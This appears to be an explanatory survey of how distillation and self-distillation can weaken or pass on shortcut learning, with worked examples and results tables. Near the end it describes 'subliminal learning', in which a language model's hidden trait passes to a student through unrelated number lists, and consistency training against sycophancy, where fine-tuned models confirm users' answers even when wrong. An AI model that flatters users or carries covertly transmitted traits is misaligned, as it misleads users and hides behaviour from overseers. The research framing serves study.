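Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, make the target less confident on examples that a shortcut alone can solve. Their method, confidence regularisation, starts from a shortcut that researchers already know, such as the link between word overlap and entailment in natural language inference. Utama and colleagues trained a small classifier that saw only measures of word overlap. For each training example, the bias weight β is the probability that this classifier gave to the correct label. They then trained BERT as the teacher and rescaled its probabilities p over the K labels:

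$$S(p,\beta)_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

The student, another BERT model of the same size, learned to match the rescaled probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.8. Raising each probability to the power 1 − β = 0.2 gives about (0.979, 0.549, 0.549), and dividing by their sum gives (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). If β is 0.2, the result is (0.83, 0.08, 0.08), so the target still strongly favors the first label when the shortcut doesn't help.

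A two-label example shows how this can change what the student relies on. Suppose the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time, a causal feature matches it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The teacher has memorised the training data and always gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. The shortcut-only model gives a probability of 0.9 to the label the shortcut predicts, so β is 0.9 when the shortcut is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. After rescaling, the correct label's probability is 0.573 when the shortcut is right and 0.934 when it is wrong.

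The two features disagree in 26% of examples. The shortcut is right in 18% and the causal feature in 8%. Among these examples, the average target for the label that the shortcut suggests is

$$\text{before: } \frac{0.18\times0.95+0.08\times0.05}{0.26}=0.67$$

$$\text{after: } \frac{0.18\times0.573+0.08\times0.066}{0.26}=0.42$$

A student that uses only these two features now follows the causal one when they disagree. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 80% on test data where the shortcut is no better than chance, but falls from 90% to 80% on data like the training data.

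The experiments on natural language inference did not have that drawback. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, which resembles the training data, and on HANS, where word overlap is misleading.

| BERT trained on MNLI | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Plain self-distillation | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary labels, examples weighted by the rescaled target | 84.7% | 65.3% |
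| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% |

Plain self-distillation improved accuracy on HANS, so it can weaken a shortcut, but rescaling the targets more than doubled the gain. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% when the hypothesis was a run of consecutive words from the premise, such as "the actor danced" from "the doctor near the actor danced", but only from 72.4% to 73.3% when the hypothesis just rearranged the premise's words. An older method that gives less weight to examples the shortcut can solve reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set.

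On fact-checking data, where words in the claim were the shortcut, confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 57.9% to 60.5% on one specially balanced test set and from 64.4% to 66.2% on another. Accuracy on familiar claims rose by 0.6 points.

The method did much worse at deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. On PAWS, a test set of question pairs with nearly the same words, BERT recognised only 9.8% of the pairs with different meanings. Confidence regularisation raised this to 19.8%, still far below chance, and accuracy on familiar pairs with the same meaning fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. Word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the Quora training examples, and β was above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most targets were therefore close to uniform, which left the student little to learn from. Confidence regularisation needs enough examples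 that the shortcut can't solve, and someone has to identify the shortcut in advance.

### Blending in a corrected prediction

Rescaling flattens the teacher's prediction but doesn't change which answer ranks highest. Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, use a second prediction that can rank the answers differently. Their main task is answering questions about pictures, where the wording of the question is a shortcut. If most training questions that begin with "is" have the answer "yes", a model can answer them without looking at the picture.

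The teacher has a main network and an extra branch that captures the shortcut, in this case by reading only the question. Ordinary training fits both parts together. The teacher then makes one prediction with the question's direct effect and another with that effect removed. The second prediction estimates what the teacher would answer if the wording alone had no influence. Niu and Zhang call this counterfactual reasoning, although it doesn't involve editing images or questions. The student is the main network without the extra branch.

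For each example, the method compares the loss of the ordinary prediction, L_ord, with that of the corrected one, L_cor. The student's target is

$$P_T = w\,P_{\text{label}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{cor}},\qquad w=\frac{L_{\text{ord}}}{L_{\text{ord}}+L_{\text{cor}}}$$

Suppose the question is "Is that an electric oven?", the picture doesn't make the answer clear, and the recorded answer is "yes". The ordinary prediction gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05, and the corrected prediction gives it 0.55, for a loss of 0.60. The weight w is then 0.08, and the target for "yes" is about 0.59. When the ordinary prediction has the larger loss, the shortcut probably did not help, and the target moves towards the recorded answer.

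Niu and Zhang tested the method on VQA-CP v2, in which common answers differ between training and test. For example, most questions about which sport a picture shows have the answer "tennis" in training and "baseball" at test. They also used VQA v2, where the answers follow the same pattern in training and test. The table compares three teachers, each of which removes the shortcut differently, with their students.

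| Teacher | VQA-CP v2: teacher | VQA-CP v2: student | VQA v2: teacher | VQA v2: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 52.01% | 51.31% | 56.35% | 62.05% |
| CF-VQA | 55.05% | 55.17% | 60.94% | 63.40% |
| CSS | 58.95% | 60.17% | 56.98% | 62.57% |

Networks without any correction scored 37% to 40% on the shifted data of VQA-CP v2 and about 63% on the familiar data of VQA v2. The teachers therefore account for nearly all the improvement on shifted data, and distillation mainly restores accuracy on familiar data. The best teacher, CSS, also trains on counterfactual examples. Niu and Zhang say the main limitation of their method is that it depends on a good corrected teacher. Progress on shifted data was uneven, since all three students did worse than their teachers on questions that ask for a number.

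With the CSS teacher, giving more weight to whichever prediction fits the training label cut accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 60.17% to 43.59%, while a fixed half-and-half mixture scored 50.69%. A prediction can fit the training labels well because it uses the shortcut, so giving it more weight brings the shortcut back.

In a second task, models had to search a passage for the answer to a question, and in every training passage the answer was in the first sentence. When the answer was elsewhere in test passages, BERT gave the exact answer 11.0% of the time. The corrected teacher reached 71.3% and its student 72.1%.

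In both tasks, Niu and Zhang chose what the extra branch could capture. Their choice added information from outside the training labels, much as the word-overlap features supplied by Utama and colleagues did. A question-only branch can't reveal a shortcut within the picture.

### Aligning shallow layers with deep ones

*Debiasify* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2025) does not need such advance knowledge. It assumes that a network's shallow layers, which process the image first, represent shortcuts more clearly than its deep layers do. To check this, the researchers trained a network to recognise attributes such as blond hair in CelebA photographs, then used a simple linear classifier to predict the person's gender from each layer. The classifier's accuracy generally fell with depth. This shows where information about gender is easiest to read, but not which layer's information determines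 the network's answer.

The method has three steps. It adds a second classifier after a shallow layer and trains the whole network briefly on the ordinary labels. Next, it clusters the shallow features of the images within each class. For "wearing a necklace", one cluster might contain mostly women and another mostly men. Training then pulls every cluster towards the distribution of the whole class in the deep layer:

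$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\sum_y\sum_k \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_y,P_{k,y}) + \mathrm{KL}(c_s,c_d)$$

P_y is the distribution of deep features for class y, and P_{k,y} is the distribution of shallow features in cluster k of the same class. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The last term makes the shallow classifier's prediction c_s agree with the deep classifier's prediction c_d. If the clusters of men and women come to have the same features, the shallow layer has less information about gender to pass on.

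Bayasi and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and Fitzpatrick, a set of skin-condition photographs in which skin tone is the possible shortcut. Of the methods compared, only group DRO used group labels in training.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Debiasify without cluster alignment | Debiasify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
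| CelebA, necklace | 2.7% | 24.3% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| CelebA, double chin | 21.3% | 72.9% | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| Fitzpatrick | 36.7% | 56.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% |

The full method did best on all four tasks, but cluster alignment explains only part of the gain. On the necklace task, the method without alignment raised accuracy by more than 53 points, and adding alignment raised it by less than 5 more. The version without alignment still has the shallow classifier and the agreement term. With alignment but no agreement term, worst-group accuracy was 59.1% on necklaces and 84.7% on Waterbirds. No experiment removed both terms, so the contribution of the shallow classifier alone is unknown.

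For brown hair, the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% and an average across groups of 86.2%. These can't both be right, because the worst group can't score above the average. The paper's claimed 9-point improvement on that task is therefore unreliable.

The results only weakly support the assumption about shallow layers. Bayasi and colleagues aligned the second of the network's four blocks by default, but aligning the third instead still gave 86.4% on Waterbirds. The number of clusters mattered more on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy on the necklace task was 56.4% with two clusters per class, 61.0% with the default eight and 63.5% with sixteen. The number is hard to choose without group labels.

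### Pushing the student away from an early checkpoint

Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, assume that a teacher picks up shortcuts early in training and later relies on them less. They save a copy of the teacher after 15% of its training and push the student away from that copy. The teacher is a separate model, usually larger than the student, so this is ordinary distillation rather than self-distillation, but it belongs with these methods because any clue about the shortcut comes from the teacher's own training and not from a person.

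The method adds two losses to ordinary distillation. For each image, let s, f and e be the normalised features of the student, the final teacher and the early teacher. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{TC}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s\cdot f/\tau)}{\exp(s\cdot f/\tau)+\exp(s\cdot e/\tau)+\text{other images}}$$

The loss falls when the student's features resemble the final teacher's more than the early teacher's. The "other images" term contains the final teacher's features for different images, which the student should also avoid matching.

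The suppression loss penalises the student for using the four directions in which the teacher's features changed most. They come from the average of ΔhΔhᵀ, where Δh is the difference between the early and final features before normalisation. Only the amount above 0.1 is penalised, so if 0.6 of the student's normalised feature lies along these directions, the penalty is 0.5.

This calculation ignores the sign of the change, so a feature that grew counts as much as one that shrank. Suppose the early teacher has a strength of 1.0 on the shortcut and 0.6 on the causal feature, and the final teacher has 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is (0.8, −0.2), which is mostly the shortcut, so the penalty works as intended. But if the strengths go from (1.0, 0.2) to (1.0, 1.0), the difference is (0, −0.8), and the penalty discourages the causal feature. The contrastive loss would still favour that feature, so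 the two losses would conflict.

Raza and colleagues state that they need most of the change to occur in the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) gives reason to doubt that this is generally true. In its experiments, networks did not forget shortcuts even after they had fully learned the causal features, and the two learning phases were not always separate. This resembles the second set of numbers above.

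Raza and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-100, the teacher's use of the directions they penalised roughly halved between the early checkpoint and the end of training. This decline doesn't establish that the directions were shortcuts, because they could also contain crude early features that the teacher later refined.

The main tests measure ordinary accuracy, image segmentation and resistance to image corruption. None includes a known spurious correlation or reports worst-group accuracy, so they do not show whether the method reduces shortcut reliance. The method had the highest ordinary accuracy on 11 of 13 teacher–student pairs. (The paper's conclusion gives 10, but its individual results add up to 11.) On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its error was 0.2 to 0.8 points lower than that of standard distillation on five of six pairs. On the sixth, its error was 94.2, compared with 93.7 for standard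 distillation.

An existing method that treats an early checkpoint as a good example raised corruption error on five of the same six pairs, in one case from 86.2 to 90.9. Early features therefore seem less robust to corruption. But blurring an image or adding noise doesn't change the relation between background and label, so robustness to corruption is weak evidence about shortcut reliance.

Raza and colleagues acknowledge that corruption tests are not enough, and they also tested on stylised images, artistic renditions and difficult natural photographs. Stylised images test shortcut reliance most directly because they change texture, which networks often use instead of shape. In one test on stylised images, the new method scored 49.1% and standard distillation scored 48.1%.

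The method also did slightly worse than standard distillation on one heavily compressed student (73.13% versus 73.32%). Raza and colleagues suggest that a very small network may need the simple cues that the method suppresses, though such a small gap is weak evidence for this.

### When the causal feature is the easy one

Suppose a classifier separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour, the causal feature, which is easy to learn, or by the fine weave of the trays in which ripe tomatoes usually lie in the training photographs, which is harder to detect. If poor lighting reduces colour's agreement with the label to 90%, and the weave agrees with it 80% of the time, a weak model will learn colour first.

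Confidence regularisation based on that model gives the same numbers as the two-label example, with the roles reversed. The student follows the tray whenever tray and colour disagree. In a shop where the trays have nothing to do with ripeness, its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. A person choosing the weak model's inputs would probably notice that colour matters, so the danger is greater if a program looks for shortcuts automatically, which Utama and colleagues propose as future work.

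Introspective Distillation has a similar weakness when the wording of a question is legitimate evidence. If someone asks what colour the snow is and the picture is dark, "white" is a sensible answer, but removing the question's direct effect makes the model less likely to give it. With Anti-Shortcut Distillation, if the teacher learned colour early and the weave later, the contrastive loss would push the student towards the weave.

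Debiasify is less prone to this mistake because it aligns clusters only within a class. It may give ripe tomatoes of different shades similar features while keeping them distinct from green ones. But it can remove the tray shortcut only if some ripe tomatoes lie in other trays and the shallow features place them in a separate cluster. If every ripe tomato lies in a woven tray, all their clusters share the weave, and aligning them leaves the shortcut in place.

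## Whether a teacher's robustness reaches the student

Besides altering the targets, researchers can try to weaken a shortcut during distillation by making the teacher robust first, in the hope that the student inherits its robustness. Cheng and colleagues tested this approach with eight debiasing methods, which are training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Much of the robustness did not transfer. On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on familiar data and 7.3 points below on data where the shortcut misleads.

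### Distilling debiased teachers

The experiments covered language inference, matching Quora questions, recognising blond hair in CelebA and telling waterbirds from landbirds. The distribution-shifted text came from HANS and PAWS, where word overlap is misleading. For images, the measure was worst-group accuracy. The models came from four families, each in five sizes. The BERT models ranged from 2 to 24 layers.

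Several of the text methods train a product of experts. A deliberately limited model learns the shortcut, and training multiplies its probabilities by the main model's:

$$p(c) \propto p_{\text{main}}(c)\,p_{\text{limited}}(c)$$

Suppose there are two labels. If the limited model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the normalized product reaches 0.9 even when the main model is at 0.5, so the main model has little to learn from that example. If the limited model gives the correct label 0.1, the main model must reach 0.9 to bring the product to 0.5. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the limited model.

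A small student may do worse than a large teacher just because it is small. Cheng and colleagues therefore also trained models of the student's size with the same debiasing method but no teacher. On shifted text, these models scored within about a point of the distilled students. On images, students sometimes scored lower with a teacher than without one. In the worst group, the difference was 7.5 points for the smallest students taught by the second-largest teachers, and 2.3 points for students as large as those teachers. Distilled students were slightly more accurate on familiar data and also more confident, which may have hurt them on shifted data.

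Students kept more of the teacher's robustness when the two models were close in size. A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest student under ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with a larger one widened the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

The loss of robustness also depended on the test. The researchers also used SNLI and another paraphrase dataset, which differ from the training data without targeting one shortcut. Results on these varied much more with the student's size than results on HANS and PAWS did. A larger student could become more prone to one bias and less prone to another, which an average can hide. Two of the text debiasing methods were especially sensitive to model size and random seed.

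### What changed inside the students

To find out why robustness was lost, Cheng and colleagues compared the layers of teachers and students using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same examples, with the averages subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 when the activations match apart from rotation and scale, and 0 when they are unrelated. On familiar inputs, early student layers resembled early teacher layers, and later ones resembled later ones. On shifted inputs, the middle and late layers no longer matched well. The student had learned to imitate the teacher's processing only on the kind of data used for distillation.

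The researchers then estimated how much each component contributed to the answer. Attention heads, which combine information from different words, had moderately positive effects in the teachers and negative effects in the distilled students. Cheng and colleagues suggest that matching outputs neglects the contribution of earlier layers. But attention heads also had negative effects in the students trained without a teacher, which were no less robust, so the change of sign alone cannot explain the loss of robustness.

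### Three remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried three changes to the procedure. First, they trained both teacher and student on better data, using filtered synthetic examples for the text tasks and equal numbers of examples from every group for the image tasks. Second, they distilled repeatedly, one size down at a time, with each student teaching the next. Third, they initialized the student with the teacher's weights, or with those of the teacher's first few layers if the student was smaller.

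| Procedure | Teacher–student difference, familiar data | Teacher–student difference, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 5.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Better data | 2.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Repeated distillation | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 points | 6.5 points |

Better data helped most, although more on familiar data than on shifted data. The paper also reports that the difference in spurious gap fell from 12.7 to 8.2 points with better data, but neither figure follows from the other columns under the paper's own definition of the gap. Better data also changed the teacher's training, so the differences between student and teacher could have shrunk because the teacher got worse. The students' own accuracies would show whether that happened.

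### Why matching outputs leaves the shortcut open

A robust teacher does not rely on the shortcut, but the shortcut can still predict its outputs on biased data. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) used teachers already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and students that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. The paper added a handwritten digit to the corner of the students' training images, with 0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on. In the test images the digits were random.

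The teacher recognises a flamingo by its appearance. A student that reads the "1" can give nearly the same output. Suppose the task has only two classes, and the teacher gives "flamingo" a probability of 0.99 for half the flamingo pictures and 0.91 for the rest. The best a digit-reading student can do is answer 0.95 every time. Its average forward KL divergence from the teacher is

$$\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.99\,\|\,0.95)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(0.91\,\|\,0.95)\approx 0.019$$

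where each number stands for the probability of "flamingo". A student that always answers 0.5 has an average divergence of about 0.514, so reading the digit removes 96% of the loss. Only the remaining 4% rewards attention to the bird. If the teacher gave every flamingo the same probability, nothing would remain.

Matching internal features can leave more for the student to learn, because two flamingos with the same digit usually produce different activations in the teacher. SubDistill, the most successful method in the comparison, selects directions in the teacher's activations that matter for the bird task. At several layers, it trains the student to reproduce them:

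$$L_{\text{layer}}=\left\|V(a_S-\mu_S)-U^{\top}(a_T-\mu_T)\right\|^2$$

Here a_S and a_T are the student's and teacher's activations, μ_S and μ_T are their averages, U selects the relevant directions, and V rotates the student's activations to line up with them. Three other methods in the comparison also matched internal features.

| Teacher and student | Images with digits | Outputs only | Best of three other feature methods | SubDistill |
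|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and a smaller version | 0% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| | 50% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| | 100% | 45.6% | 61.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 and MobileNetV4 | 0% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| | 50% | 62.7% | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| | 100% | 32.0% | 30.7% | 66.9% |
| Vision transformer and EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| | 50% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 92.1% |
| | 100% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 58.3% |

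The teachers scored at least 97% in every condition, and guessing would score 20%. When every training image had a digit, two of the output-only students did only slightly better than guessing. Students trained on the same teacher-student pairs with feature-matching methods other than SubDistill did no better, so aligning internal features isn't enough in itself. SubDistill's accuracy fell much less, but it still lost 38 points on the transformer pair.

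Chormai and colleagues also covered parts of each image and swapped its digit for another. The teacher and the SubDistill student depended mainly on the bird, while the output-only student depended mainly on the digit. All the methods benefited because the researchers used validation images with random digits to choose how strongly to match the features. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut wouldn't have such images.

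*Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) extends the idea by matching the two models' heat maps. If the teacher ignores a digit, its heat map gives the digit no weight, and the student must learn to do the same. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, the method's reported accuracy on shifted data is 98.2%, compared with 92.1% for matching deep features. This method too requires a teacher that already ignores the shortcut.

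### A teacher trained on a few clean images

A hospital may have a large, biased collection of images but only enough expert time to clean a small part of it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) fine-tuned a teacher on a clean fifth of the data and trained the student on the rest. They added a shortcut to the student's images, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. The tasks included detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and malignancy in photographs of skin.

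The method attaches a probe, a simple classifier, to intermediate layers of both networks. With p_i for the student's prediction at layer i and q_i for the teacher's, the student minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}}+\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

Suppose an early teacher layer gives the disease a probability of only 0.6, because little of the evidence is visible there yet. A student layer that detects the noise might give 0.99. The divergence is then 0.46, so training pushes the student to make the noise harder to read at that layer. After each pass through the data, the researchers retrain the student's probes while holding the rest of the network fixed, so that the probes continue to reflect what each layer contains.

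The table shows results when the shortcut matched the label in every student training image. The score is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test images contained the shortcut equally often in both classes.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Distilling the final output only | Distilling five intermediate layers as well | Ordinary training on clean images |
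|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, noise | 0.489 | 0.606 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| Chest X-rays, fixed square | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Skin, noise | 0.521 | 0.632 | 0.775 | 0.749 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.777 | 0.809 |

With intermediate guidance, the student performed nearly as well as a network trained on clean images. On X-rays with the fixed square, a student that matched only the teacher's final output detected 66 percentage points more of the diseased cases when the shortcut helped than when it misled. Intermediate guidance reduced this difference to 8 points.

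Discouraging early confidence evidently provides part of the benefit, even without a teacher. As a control, Boland and colleagues pushed every intermediate prediction towards equal probabilities. This gave an AUC of 0.677 on X-rays with the square and 0.753 on skin images with noise. The trained teacher improved on these results.

Which layers to intervene on also depends on the shortcut. Noise made networks overconfident in their earliest layers, while squares did so only in later ones. Debiasify's assumption, described in the previous section, that shallow layers represent shortcuts most clearly may therefore not hold for every shortcut.

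In a test with synthetic brain scans, a subtle change in shape agreed with the disease in 65% of cases, and the validation data had the same bias. Distillation still reduced the difference in detection rates, though not as much as training on clean scans did. The teacher needs clean data, but as few as 56 skin images gave a substantial improvement over ordinary training.

### A teacher that sees only the cause

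Changing a teacher's input can also keep it from using the shortcut. Zapzalka and Makar (2026), in *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information*, train the teacher on a mediator, the variable through which the label affects the image. For example, knee osteoarthritis narrows the joint space, and the narrowing appears on an X-ray. The teacher predicts the diagnosis from expert measurements of the joint space. The student then learns to predict the teacher's probability from the X-ray alone, so it doesn't need the measurements when in use.

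In symbols, Y is the diagnosis, M the measurement and X the X-ray. The teacher's target and the student's best prediction are

$$g(M)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid M],\qquad f(X)=\mathbb{E}[g(M)\mid X]$$

Suppose disease and no disease are equally common, narrowing agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time, and a mark on the X-ray agrees with it 95% of the time, with independent errors. For a knee with narrowing but no mark, a student trained on the diagnoses gives odds of disease of 4 × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.21, or a probability of 0.17. The teacher uses only the narrowing and gives 0.80. If a student trained on the teacher's probabilities can detect the narrowing, using the mark won't help it match them.

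The method assumes that the mediator carries the label's whole causal effect on the input and that the student can recover the mediator exactly from the input. If the narrowing isn't visible on the X-ray, the mark again helps the student predict what the teacher saw. In the example, a student that can detect only the mark would predict 0.66 when it is present and 0.34 when it is absent. That is still much better than the 0.95 and 0.05 it would learn from the diagnoses, so a failed assumption weakens the protection without removing it.

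A 2024 workshop version of the work compares the method with self-distillation, in which the teacher sees the full input. For linear classifiers, Zapzalka and Makar bound the Rademacher complexity of each teacher, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random labels:

$$R_{\text{self}}\le\frac{A\sqrt{B_{\parallel}^2+B_{\perp}^2}}{\sqrt n},\qquad R_{\text{mediator}}\le\frac{A\,B_{\parallel}}{\sqrt n}$$

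Here n is the number of examples, and A limits the size of the weights. B∥ limits the size of the part of the input that contains the mediator, and B⊥ limits the size of the rest, including shortcuts. If B∥ is 3 and B⊥ is 4, self-distillation needs 25/9, or about 2.8, times as many examples to reach the same bound. These are upper limits, so the true difference may be smaller. The comparison also assumes that the shortcut is unrelated to the label in both training and test data, so it concerns how quickly each teacher learns and does not directly measure robustness.

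The workshop experiments included food reviews, bird photographs and X-rays with an added box. When the shortcut matched the label in every training example, the student performed better on shifted data than a network with ordinary regularisation. Group DRO did not help, because it cannot reduce the error on groups absent from the training data. For food reviews, the mediator was the review's summary, which probably omits some of the reasons for the reviewer's score. The student still did better on most test distributions, but worse on those close to the training data.

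The researchers also had each teacher label only examples that it had not trained on. Otherwise, a large teacher can memorise the diagnoses and return them as its predictions, and the student then learns from the same labels that encouraged the shortcut. Leaving out this step made results clearly worse on the birds and the food reviews, but made no difference on the knee data, where the teacher was very small.

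### Errors pass on more readily than correct answers

A teacher that has memorised its training labels passes little on to its student, whether helpful or harmful. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) measured what students learn from their teachers in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, mainly using self-distillation, with the same architecture and starting weights for student and teacher. One control was a network trained without a teacher, on the same data in a different order. The other kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class.

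The study measured how often each student gave the teacher's answer when the teacher was right and when it was wrong, then subtracted the control's figures. In most cases where distillation made the student clearly more like the teacher, agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones.

When teachers fitted 99.98% of their training labels on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, students' agreement with the teachers' errors rose by only about 0.2 points. Teachers trained on randomly altered images fitted only 84% of their training labels but were more accurate on new images, and agreement with their errors rose by about 12 points. The paper's overall agreement figures imply a rise of only two or three points on answers that the teacher got right.

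Some of this asymmetry is expected. On street-number images, a typical teacher was right 95.2% of the time, and an independently trained network disagreed with it on only 4.5% of all images. The two networks therefore already agreed on at least 95.3% of the images the teacher got right, so agreement there could rise by less than five points. It had more room to rise on the images the teacher got wrong. The result does not establish that errors are easier to learn, but the student still ends up with more of the teacher's particular mistakes.

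The equal-probability control often produced the most accurate students. On the altered TinyImageNet images, it reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for distillation. Better accuracy after self-distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student learned anything from the teacher. Boland and colleagues similarly found that lower confidence alone gave some protection. In a separate language experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues modified a teacher to make one specific mistake and report that distillation reliably passed that mistake to the student.

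A teacher's shortcuts are most dangerous when they cause errors the student would not have made alone. If both models would learn the same shortcut from the data, distillation adds little harm. Distillation is riskier for a student trained on cleaner data than its teacher was.

### Weak teachers and mismatched data

If a student is more capable than its teacher, it may be able to correct the teacher's mistakes. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, study this when one group is rare. The teacher learns from labelled data with a share η_ℓ of rare examples, then labels a new set, with a share η_u, for the student. In their regression model, the part of each model's error that comes from these shares is proportional to

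$$\text{teacher: } \|(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)\mu_T\|^2,\qquad \text{student: } \|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\mu_T+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\,\mu_S\|^2$$

where η_t is the rare group's share at test. The vectors μ_T and μ_S describe how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's and student's features, and the matrix Ξ measures how similar those features are.

If the features are unrelated, Ξ is zero and the student's error depends only on η_u − η_ℓ. For example, if the test set has equal groups and the teacher's training data contain 40% rare examples, the squared difference between those shares is 0.1² = 0.01. If the student's data contain only 10% rare examples, the squared difference from the teacher's share is 0.3² = 0.09, nine times as large. The student may then do worse than its weaker teacher, however many examples it gets. As in any regression, the teacher's labels are most reliable near the average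 of its training data, and a different mix of groups moves the student's data away from that average.

Surprisingly, balancing the student's data can make the student worse when the teacher has learned from biased data. Liu and colleagues found this on four image datasets with ten pairs of pretrained networks. On average, the student did better than a biased teacher when its data had the same imbalance as the teacher's, but this advantage shrank as they added rare examples to the student's data. Adding rare examples helped when the teacher was balanced.

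The theory leaves out part of the shortcut problem because the feature that separates the groups in its regression model does not predict the label, so using it would not improve the student's predictions. The formulas describe how a teacher's estimation errors spread through imbalanced data. Real shortcuts appear only in the image experiments.

Their remedy retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels:

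$$L=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here p is the student's probability for the teacher's label. If p is 0.01, the loss is 4.61 in ordinary training and 1.37 under this formula with q = 0.7. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and imbalance. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% relative to the standard procedure. When the teacher is biased and the student's data are balanced, selecting confident examples tends to remove the rare group, which brings the mix of groups in the student's data closer to that in the teacher's. Most debiasing methods do the opposite and give rare examples more weight.

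Self-distillation is a special case of this model. If teacher and student have identical features, Ξ leaves μ_S unchanged and μ_S equals μ_T. The student's error becomes

$$\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\mu_T+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\mu_T\|^2=\|(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)\mu_T\|^2$$

which is exactly the teacher's. The mix of groups in the student's data no longer matters, and the student inherits the error in full.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

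A teacher can pass on behaviour to a similar student even through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models.

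A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved from the shared start by a small amount εΔ_T. On any input, its outputs change by about εJΔ_T, where J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes one small step to match those outputs under squared error, the direction of its step is Δ_S = εJᵀJΔ_T, and

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

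The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher's step came from learning a shortcut, the student can move towards that shortcut even when it trains on examples that don't contain it. The calculation covers a single small step, but the owl experiment suggests that the effect can persist through full training.

For self-distillation, this means that removing every visible trace of a shortcut from the training text may not be enough. The risk is highest when the student starts from the teacher's weights, as it usually does with language models, and should be lower for image classifiers that restart from random weights. The same mechanism could also help reduce shortcut reliance. If unlearning a shortcut moved the teacher's weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in that direction too. This fits the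 finding of Cheng and colleagues that robustness passes best between models of similar size, and it makes the choice of teacher more important when the two models are nearly the same.

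## Language models trained on their own answers to prompts without the misleading cue

Consistency training combines self-distillation with counterfactual data augmentation. It deletes a misleading cue from a prompt, which doesn't change the correct answer, and then trains the model to give its own answer to the edited prompt in response to the original.

Most of this work concerns sycophancy, where the shortcut is the user's opinion. To produce sycophantic models, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. This setup shows how the shortcut arises, because checking the arithmetic and simply agreeing led to the same replies throughout training, just as shape and position always agreed for the stars and moons. They then tested whether the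 models would also confirm wrong answers.

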